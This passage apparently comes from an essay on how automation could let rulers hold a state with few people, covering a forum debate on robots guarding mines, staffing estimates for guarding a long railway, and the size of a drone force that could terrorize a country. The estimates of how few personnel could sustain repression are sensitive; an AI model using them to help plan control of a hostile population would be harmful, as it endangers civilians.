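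Rulers who do not want to govern could hold a state with the fewest people. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the same forum as the Microsoft and Boeing estimate, suggests that control of automated infrastructure may come to matter more to states than taxes from a large workforce. In the comments, a defender of the post argued that a ruler does not need the population's support as long as robots can hold the mines that supply materials for more robots. A critic replied that no number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Another commenter thought the disagreement was about how willing the ruler would be to use mass violence.

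The critic is probably right about an ordinary economy, which needs millions of people to turn up for work, but "no number" is an overstatement for a single mine. In the earlier border example, sensors and response teams covered 60 kilometres of fence with 250 employees. At that rate, a 600-kilometre railway from a mine to a port would need 2,500 employees. They could deal with thieves and small groups of saboteurs, but not with attacks along the whole line at once.

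Terrorizing a population without governing it takes even fewer people. A force like Haiti's drone task force, scaled up to a country of 30 million, would have a little over 300 members. It would not collect taxes, run prisons or keep roads open, so its size does not indicate how many staff a state needs.
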